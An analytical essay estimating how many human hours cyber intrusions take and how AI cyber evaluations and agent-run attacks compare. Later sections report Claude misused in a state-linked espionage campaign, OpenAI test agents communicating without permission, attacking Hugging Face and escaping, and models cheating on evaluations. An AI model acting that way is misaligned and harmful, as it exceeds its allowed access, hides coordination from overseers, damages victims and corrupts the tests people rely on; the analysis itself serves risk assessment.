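The researchers settled on 200 hours, with a range from 75 to 500, and gave the most weight to the capacity estimate. The other two estimates are not fully independent of each other, because both rely on the same 10% success rate.

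The estimate from past successes may also be too high because part of it treats each affiliate of LockBit, a ransomware service, as one person. LockBit had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues use this as a rate per person, although elsewhere they count some affiliates as groups of ten. In total, they count 700 affiliates and 3,000 people, or about four people per affiliate. Dividing the successes among them would reduce the estimate from 350 attempts a year to about 80. Two men convicted of working for LockBit had each carried out at least four to six attacks a year, which supports the higher figure, but prosecutors may be more likely to catch unusually active criminals.

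We can turn the 200 attempts into hours, but the result depends on whose time and which attempts we count.

| What the hours cover | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work on an average attempt | 4.25 × 8 | 34 |
| Hands-on work on a completed attack | 10 × 8 | 80 |
| The whole group's time per attempt | 10 × 1,840 ÷ 200 | 92 |
| Hands-on work per successful attack, with failures | 34 ÷ 0.10 | 340 |
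| The whole group's time per successful attack | 92 ÷ 0.10 | 920 |
| The whole group's time per ransom paid | 92 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30) | About 3,070 |

The 920-hour figure is the closest equivalent to Conti's 320 hours per victim, since both include support staff and failed attacks. Conti could spread its support work over many more victims, which may explain part of the difference. The figure of 200 attempts a year may also be too low, since it would bring in only about six ransoms, half of what the researchers assume the group needs. With 500 attempts, the group's time per attempt would fall from 92 hours to 37, and with 75 it would rise to 245.

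The 80-hour figure is the best match for METR's task lengths, because METR averages the times of people who succeeded. Estimating how many companies the group could harm in a year requires the 920-hour figure instead.

The definition of an attempt also has to match the data. Murray and colleagues cite a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Divided among the 3,000 people, that would be about 160,000 attempts each, or 41 seconds per attempt in a working year of 1,840 hours. The count presumably includes automated scans or individual phishing emails, so it can't be used to estimate how long a serious attempt takes.

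### How risk modelers ask experts about attempts

The 200 attempts are a baseline for attackers without useful AI. The researchers assembled it from published data, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the model. They then asked nine experts to estimate how AI would change the figures. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again.

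The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attempts per year than about the chance that a particular step succeeds, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attempts has no such limit. One expert estimated one quantity at only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

None of these questions is directly about hours per attempt, so experts may unknowingly give answers that imply an impossible workload. Asking for both attempts per year and hours per attempt would provide a check. If an expert believed that a group of ten makes 500 attempts a year and spends 100 hours on each, the group would need 50,000 working hours, nearly three times what ten people work in a year.

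### An expert's hours or the attacker's?

The hours that attackers actually worked are not necessarily the hours an expert would need. Suppose a beginner spends 60 hours on an intrusion and an expert colleague spends 20. If the beginner takes three times as long as an expert would for the same work, the equivalent is:

**60 ÷ 3 + 20 = 40 expert-hours**

The 80 hours the group worked are the right figure for estimating how many attacks it can carry out, but the 40 hours are the better baseline for human time in an AI evaluation.

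The right ratio is hard to find. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes a model that sorts attackers into three skill levels and calculates an average time to compromise for each. In McQueen's model, a novice can take 19 times as long as an expert, but the times include waiting, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more work the novice does.

Rodriguez and colleagues avoided the problem by asking every expert to imagine the same median-skilled specialist, regardless of who carried out the original attack. They also asked for the least work a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the estimates wouldn't just reflect the original attackers' mistakes. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but the estimates are judgments about what someone else could do rather than records of what the attackers did.

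For Hacking Team, the estimate should probably be adjusted upward instead. Fisher had already broken into Gamma, a rival spyware company, in 2014, and a capable tester without that experience might need more than 100 hours. In METR's study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would give 500 to 1,800 hours here. That is probably far too much, because the maintainers already knew their software, while Fisher had to learn Hacking Team's network like any other intruder. A factor of two would give 200 hours, but no one has timed a second person on the same network.

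## How do the tasks in AI cyber evaluations compare with real intrusions?

Evaluators of AI systems design their own attack tasks and time people on them. Most of these tasks take an expert minutes or hours. The longest with a published human time take 12 to 25 hours and cover only part of an intrusion.

### How evaluators assign human times

AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or finding a flaw in a website. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are suitable for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest typically require more than ten years' experience.

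Six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI estimated most of its human times instead of measuring them, and it has only a few measured times for these six. The human times are therefore least certain for the tasks closest in length to a real intrusion.

AISI has a practical reason to prefer short tasks. One of its staff explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it often has little time to test a model before release, so it chose automated tests early on. Many of these tests were puzzles adapted from hacking contests or written in the same style.

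Human times also come from contests, but these are usually the fastest team's times, which can be much shorter than a typical expert's. Suppose 50 teams attempt a puzzle, their median time is four hours, and about two-thirds take between two and eight hours. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, the fastest team will typically finish in about 50 minutes. An evaluator who uses that time will rate a four-hour task as taking less than an hour.

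The tasks in Sean Peters's study ranged from half a second to 25 hours, and all the long ones came from contests. Peters later acknowledged a second weakness, that many of the human times were estimated with help from AI rather than measured from professionals. Peters's work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit that repeated the study with ten security professionals.

Lyptus Research's call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered experts paid work on tasks matched to their skills. This matching probably shortens the task times, because a specialist in one kind of flaw should find it faster than a generalist. The resulting times suit a team with a specialist for every step, but may be too low for one person doing every step.

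The choice of people can matter even more. For RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave novices and people with some technical background eight hours on contest puzzles, with help from 2025 chatbots. Both groups found the harder puzzles very difficult. When someone fails, we learn only that they need more than eight hours, even if a strong contest team needs one hour.

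### Six minutes or three hours?

The three sets of results use different success rates and limits on tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus' figures.

| Study | Success rate | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 models | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
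| Lyptus, early 2026 models | 50% | About 3 hours with 2 million tokens | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 months since 2019 |
| AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months, as estimated in February 2026 |

Progress alone probably can't explain the difference between Peters's six minutes and Lyptus's three hours. The models are about eight months apart, and if horizons doubled every 5.7 months, six minutes would have grown to 16 in that time. Lyptus's figure is about 11 times higher than that. Using the fastest team's times could account for a factor of almost five, as it did in the invented contest. Different tasks and test setups presumably explain much of the rest.

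The doubling times agree much better. If every human time in a study is too short by the same factor, the horizons are too short by that factor, but their doubling time doesn't change. Contest times are therefore more useful for measuring a trend than for deciding whether a model can do a day's work.

AISI's 16 minutes is closer to Lyptus' three hours than it appears, because it is for an 80% success rate rather than 50%, and for an older model. In METR's study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the factor is five here, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind AISI's figure, would have a 50% horizon of 80 minutes. It came out a little over four months before the models Lyptus tested. With a doubling time of 4.7 to 5.7 months, the horizon would grow to about 130 to 150 minutes over that period, 30 to 50 minutes short of Lyptus' figure. The two studies used different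 tasks and people, so this rough agreement is reasonable support for a 50% horizon of a few hours in early 2026.

AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since omitting each in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the February trend too. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

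At that point the suite can no longer measure the horizon, because it contains no tasks on which these models regularly fail. Six tasks are also weak evidence about others of the same length. A model that could solve 80% of all such tasks would have a 26% chance of solving all six in a random sample. Models can also solve a task without doing the intended work. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

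### What a larger token budget adds

AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit to compare new models with old ones, but acknowledges that results under this limit understate what the models can do. According to The Decoder, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

That increase may not come entirely from the extra tokens. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a secondhand summary of the Lyptus study, says the researchers reran the tasks the model had failed. If so, the reruns could raise the model's score but not lower it. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 75% of the time if given one retry after a failure, even with the same token budget.

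If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its odds of success fall by a factor of four each time a task becomes five times as long. A second try could then by itself raise a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours to 8.6 hours. This is an upper limit because it assumes the two tries are independent, and a model that fails a task because it lacks some skill will probably fail it again.

The cyber ranges provide better evidence that larger token budgets help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two ranges and finds that performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. Going from one million tokens to ten million thus adds about as much progress as going from ten million to 100 million. A horizon is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with both a token budget and a success rate.

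### Twenty hours on "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones and end with the theft of data from a protected internal database. A model can use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the range. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unofficial summary, gives about 14 hours for what appears to be the same range in AISI's March 2026 tests. If AISI did revise its estimate, the change is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would show that the 20 hours is a judgment rather than a measurement.

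In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

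The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid spent months inside the utilities' networks before they used such equipment to cause a blackout.

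### A harder network, but no human time

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers did not plant a route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

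GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a reason not to read too much into performance on "The Last Ones". The model nearly finished that range but never solved Zero Energy, although Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that it might succeed with more time or computing power.

The press accounts don't include how long Zero Energy would take a person, and the models' running times can't substitute for that figure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. Converting the two medians to human time at a fixed rate would give two different human times for the same network, one almost three times the other. The five months AISI spent building the range also don't measure how long a person would need to attack it.

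Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to alerts. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though the models still had no passwords. By contrast, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets had defenses that Zero Energy lacked.

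### Matching the ranges to parts of an intrusion

| Part of an intrusion | "The Last Ones" | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target from outside | No | No |
| Getting in | No, the attacker starts inside | Partly intended, but the error let models skip it |
| Exploring the network and reaching more machines | Yes, along a planted route | Yes, with no planted route |
| Reaching the objective | Yes, stealing data | Yes, gaining control of the research systems |
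| Avoiding human defenders | No | No |
| Keeping access for months | No | No |

The 20 hours on "The Last Ones" should therefore be compared only with the work real intruders do after entry. Phineas Fisher claimed to have spent about 100 hours on the Hacking Team intrusion, probably not counting preparation. One of CISA's red teams took about two weeks to get from entry to a domain controller, or up to 80 hours per person. Mandiant's red teams need five to seven days to achieve their objectives, which is 40 to 56 hours for a tester who works eight hours a day. These figures are roughly two to five times the 20 hours.

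The size of the network could explain some of this difference. Twenty hours on about 20 machines is about an hour per machine, while the professionals who attacked a university network had 4.5 seconds per machine. A person on the range also wastes less time on dead ends, because the designers built in a workable route. An intruder on a real network doesn't know whether the next machine will get them closer to their target.

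Preparation widens the gap. In the estimates by Google's security experts, reconnaissance and the preparation of malware and exploits made up 55% of the cost of an average attack. If the 20 hours corresponded to the other 45%, the complete attack would take:

**20 ÷ 0.45 = 44 hours**

That is still a small, undefended network. Starting from Fisher's 100 hours would give 222 hours, although Fisher's preparation was probably shorter than this implies.

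### Difficulty scores instead of hours

Some evaluators measure difficulty without using human times. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a method for scoring the difficulty of an entire operation, usually from 0 to 10. Test designers divide the operation into steps and score each step on five skills: finding flaws, writing exploits, gathering information, deceiving people and staying hidden. They score planning once, for the whole operation.

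If *p* is the planning score and *s₁* to *sₙ* are the scores of the *n* steps, the total is:

**score = p ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))**

Because of the logarithm, easy steps add little to the score of a hard one. Two steps that each score 3.0 give a combined score of 3.7 before planning, not 6.0, and ten such steps give 5.3.

Irregular's example is a ten-step operation based on the methods of the Russian espionage group APT29. Its total score is 5.4. Planning scores 4.2 and contributes 0.84 points to the total, and the steps contribute the remaining 4.6 or so. The two hardest steps are moving to a second machine, at 3.4, and collecting and copying out data, at 3.0. If a step with score s has a difficulty of e^s − 1, these two account for about half of the steps' combined difficulty.

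A score of 5.4 falls in the range that Irregular considers suitable for an experienced security researcher. It doesn't convert into hours, because a difficult step can be quick for someone who has the right idea, while reading 10,000 stolen documents takes a long time even though it is easy. The method also excludes malware development as such, even though it takes attackers time, because Irregular regards much of it as ordinary software engineering.

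Irregular writes that an operation can take an expert "weeks or months of guided effort". At 40 hours a week, two weeks to three months is 80 to about 520 hours, or four to 26 times AISI's estimate for "The Last Ones". The Hacking Team intrusion, at 100 hours, is near the lower end of that range. Irregular doesn't derive its statement from particular cases, and it may refer partly to elapsed time rather than hours worked.

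### Most of the skill or a small part of the work?

On one reading, a model that finishes "The Last Ones" has most of the hands-on skill a real intrusion requires. A longer campaign mostly repeats the same kinds of steps on more machines, and much of its calendar time is waiting. Irregular's example partly supports this, because its two hardest steps are the kind of work the ranges test, and staying hidden makes them almost no harder. Real networks may also be easier targets than Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this point about many companies.

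On the other reading, the ranges leave out the work that makes real campaigns long: finding a way in, learning unfamiliar systems, staying unnoticed and remembering what happened weeks earlier. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. So a model can get much better at moving through networks without getting better at hiding. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

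How quickly success falls as the work gets longer is the crux. Suppose a model finishes a 20-hour attack 60% of the time, as the newer version of Mythos Preview did. If it is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, its chance of finishing a 100-hour attack is:

**0.6⁵ = 0.08**

With the slope from METR's study, however, the model's odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.375, a 27% chance. The table repeats both calculations for a model that succeeds 95% of the time on 20-hour tasks.

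| Success at 20 hours | Assumption | Success at 100 hours | Success at 520 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Equal chance of failure in every hour | 8% | Below 0.001% |
| 60% | Slope from METR's study | 27% | 8% |
| 95% | Equal chance of failure in every hour | 77% | 26% |
| 95% | Slope from METR's study | 83% | 53% |

A 100-hour intrusion may not be a great obstacle, under either assumption, for a model that usually succeeds at 20-hour tasks. The two assumptions give quite different answers for a three-month operation, and testing on a 20-hour range can't show which is right. Neither calculation accounts for defenders or for kinds of work the range omits.

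The first reading is more convincing for a small, poorly monitored company, where the intruder can take what she wants within days, and the second for a well-defended target or for sabotage that requires specialist knowledge. In both cases, 20 hours underestimates the human time for the whole intrusion, because it leaves out the work of getting in.

A low success rate may also matter less on a range than in a real attack. If each run has a 27% chance of success, five independent runs have about an 80% chance of at least one success. Every run on a range starts with a fresh network, but a real victim who notices the first attempt can change passwords and close the way in, so the second attempt may take more work.

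## What changes when AI agents do the work?

When people carry out an intrusion, the hours they work measure the human labor involved and, roughly, how hard the intrusion was. When AI agents do the work, human hours can be a poor measure of difficulty. A person may spend one hour supervising agents on an intrusion that would have taken a hundred hours by hand. The agents' running time, counted in agent-hours, can differ from both figures.

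### The supervisors of GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organizations, a handful of which succeeded. The operators had built a framework that divided each attack into tasks and gave them to copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

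Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people accounted for 10 to 20% of the total effort. The operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as using stolen passwords. They were needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", according to Anthropic's blog post. The full report also gives times for two parts of the operation. The last column pairs low figures with low figures and high figures with high figures.

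| Part of the operation | Model's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the combined time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness, getting in and looking around | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Copying and sorting the contents of a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

These shares are well below 10 to 20%. Anthropic based its estimate partly on the number and pace of requests to the model, so its percentages may describe activity rather than hours. Anthropic also gives no times for some of the operators' work.

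If each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, four to six decisions would take 8 minutes to 2 hours. If a "campaign" is the attack on one organization, supervising all 30 attacks would take 4 to 60 hours.

That range leaves out the time spent building the framework. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that building it was the hardest part and took a lot of human labor. Like a ransomware group's malware, the framework can be reused across targets. If it took 600 hours to build and was used on 30 targets, it would add 20 hours per target, ten times the longest estimate of supervision time. If five intrusions succeeded, that would be 120 hours per success. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and those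 teams' hours are unknown.

The operators also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery. Klein told CyberScoop that the model listed a target's systems and did not continue until a person had reviewed the list.

This may explain why the group mostly operated from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off. Agents could have worked through the night, but they have to wait if they need approval and the supervisor has gone home. A request made at 6 p.m. on a Friday would go unanswered for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

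### Ten people for an unknown time

Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks". Like Microsoft's figure of 1,000 engineers for SolarWinds, the estimate gives a headcount but no duration. Ten full-time people would work 800 hours in two weeks and 5,200 in three months.

The model's running time is also a poor guide to the human work involved, because AI systems usually work faster than people. If Claude was five times faster, its 1 to 4 hours in the first row of the table would correspond to 5 to 20 hours of human work. But no one has timed a person on the same steps, and the speedup probably varies a lot from step to step.

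Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude. If an operator spent a day reading stolen files or typing commands herself, Anthropic would have no record of it, so its estimate of the human share is probably too low.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't shown which tasks AI accelerated compared with standard tools, or how often people had to step in. The comparison with standard tools matters for estimating human hours because the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. A three-hour scan takes just as long whether a person or an AI starts it, and a human tester would do something else while it ran. Counting it as three hours of human work done by AI would overstate what the model contributed.

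The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that would let others check the account. Klein replied that Anthropic shares them privately. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its blog post, which had claimed that the model made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

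These objections are good reasons not to rely on the 80 to 90% figure. They are weaker against the general pattern, in which models work for long stretches between short human reviews, especially since a group of agents later attacked a company without any human direction.

### 50,400 agent-hours at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. If all 700 had worked for three full days, the total would be:

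**700 agents × 72 hours = 50,400 agent-hours**

One person working full time would need 27 years to put in that many hours, but the figure is only an upper limit on the agents' combined running time. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about two and a half days for the activity inside Hugging Face's systems, which lowers the limit to 42,000 hours. Many agents stopped around the start of 12 July, and some may have taken part only briefly. If 500 agents had worked for 20 hours each and the other 200 for 60, the total would be 22,000 hours.

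Even an exact count of agent-hours would not be an estimate of human work. Agent-hours include time spent waiting for a program to finish or for another agent to answer. Agents also repeat each other's work, and one that was coordinating the others reported "too many duplicate efforts". If 20 agents each spend an hour on the same idea, that counts as 20 agent-hours, although one person could have tried the idea once.

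Agent-hours can understate or overstate the human hours needed, because an agent may finish a day's human work in an hour or spend a day on an idea that an expert would reject in a minute. A person might therefore have needed more than 50,400 hours. If every agent had done five hours of useful human work in each hour, with no duplication, the total would have been 252,000 human hours.

The number of actions gives another rough comparison. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, the earliest from 9 July, before the agents reached its systems. Most of them failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The table assumes a person would need five minutes for each action they repeated.

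| What the person repeats | Actions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every recorded action | 17,600 | 1,467 |
| One action from each cluster | 6,280 | 523 |
| One action in 20 | 880 | 73 |

A person would also run into dead ends, and the estimate should include those hours. But she wouldn't have time for thousands of them, so she would choose more carefully what to try. The first row is therefore probably the least realistic, unless five minutes is much too short. The other two rows still differ by a factor of seven, and the record of the agents' actions isn't enough to tell which is more realistic.

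The supervision hours are easier to estimate, and were essentially zero. OpenAI's staff set up the test, but nobody directed the attack. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that employees began to see signs of the agents' escape on the weekend of 18 July, five days after Hugging Face cut off their access. A human team would have needed at least days and perhaps months to carry out the same attack.

### Work that shrinks and waits that don't

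Faster agents shorten every step that consists of work. Adding agents, like adding people, shortens only the steps they can divide among themselves. The table's entries are inferred from the nature of each activity.

| Activity | Faster agents | More agents |
|---|---|---|
| Searching systems and files | Save time | Save time |
| Trying many possible ways in | Save time | Save time, but the victim may notice sooner |
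| Writing and testing code | Save time | Save some time |
| Steps that depend on the previous result | Save time | Make little difference |
| Waiting for an employee or administrator to act | Make no difference | Help only if they can approach more people or watch more machines |
| Waiting for a patch that reveals a flaw | Make no difference, unless they find the flaw themselves | The same |
| Waiting for orders | Make no difference | Make no difference |

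Suppose an intrusion takes one person 60 hours of work, spread over seven and a half eight-hour days, plus nine days of waiting for an administrator to sign in, for a total of 16.5 days. If agents do the same work in three hours, the intrusion still lasts a little over nine days. Working time falls by 95% but elapsed time by only 45%, so an investigator who looked only at the dates would miss most of the reduction in work.

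Waiting matters less to an attacker with many targets. Agents can work on 30 organizations at once, so a nine-day wait at one doesn't delay work on the others. Each intrusion may last almost as long as before while the number of intrusions rises.

Some waits had already disappeared without much help from AI. Attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch have to wait for the patch's release, but Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. A few flaws exploited months in advance may account for much of that average.

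AI also saves defenders time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyze its record of the attack in hours, work that would usually have taken days. If victims can detect and remove intruders sooner, attacking agents will have less time to work.

### How common are intrusions by AI?

Mandiant judged from more than 500,000 hours of investigations that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". It did find attackers using AI, for example in malware that queries a language model while it runs.

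Mandiant's judgment is a strong reason not to treat GTG-1002 as typical, but it concerns why intrusions succeed, not who does the work. If a company leaves an old password in use, the password is the cause of the breach whether a person or an agent tries it. The victim's records may not show which one did. Hugging Face did recognize that agents were behind the intrusion into its systems, but when it first disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model they used.

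Later data suggest that AI is doing more of the work, though none of the data measure AI's share of all intrusions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic found that AI executed or orchestrated most of the operations described. They include campaigns by a hacktivist, a group of criminals and a state spy. Anthropic believes these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. But Anthropic chose these cases because someone had misused Claude, so we would expect AI to play a large role in them.

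Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes data on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them (560) had used AI to write malware. Agents can shorten that work considerably, but these figures are for accounts rather than intrusions, and some of the users may never have reached a victim.

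### Which hours to count

The hours a person would have needed are still the right measure of a task's difficulty. Irregular scores its tests by difficulty for people because difficulty for models is "a less established concept". For estimating how many attacks a group can carry out, the right figure is the supervisor's hours.

Murray and colleagues' ransomware group of ten shows how far apart the two can be. An average attempt takes the group 34 hours of hands-on work and 92 hours in all. If agents do the hands-on work and a member spends two hours supervising them, the hands-on time falls by a factor of 17. An evaluator should still rate the task at 34 hours, or 80 for a completed attack. But the group's total time per attempt becomes:

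**92 − 34 + 2 = 60 hours**

The group could then make about 307 attempts a year instead of 200, an increase of about half. Most of its time would go into other work, such as negotiating with victims and maintaining servers. To grow much further, it would have to hand that work to agents too.

Supervision can also take longer than two hours. Checking on each of 700 agents for just five minutes would take 58 hours. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. An attacker would face a similar problem if she needed to know exactly what her agents had done, but could skip most of the checking if she cared only whether they succeeded.
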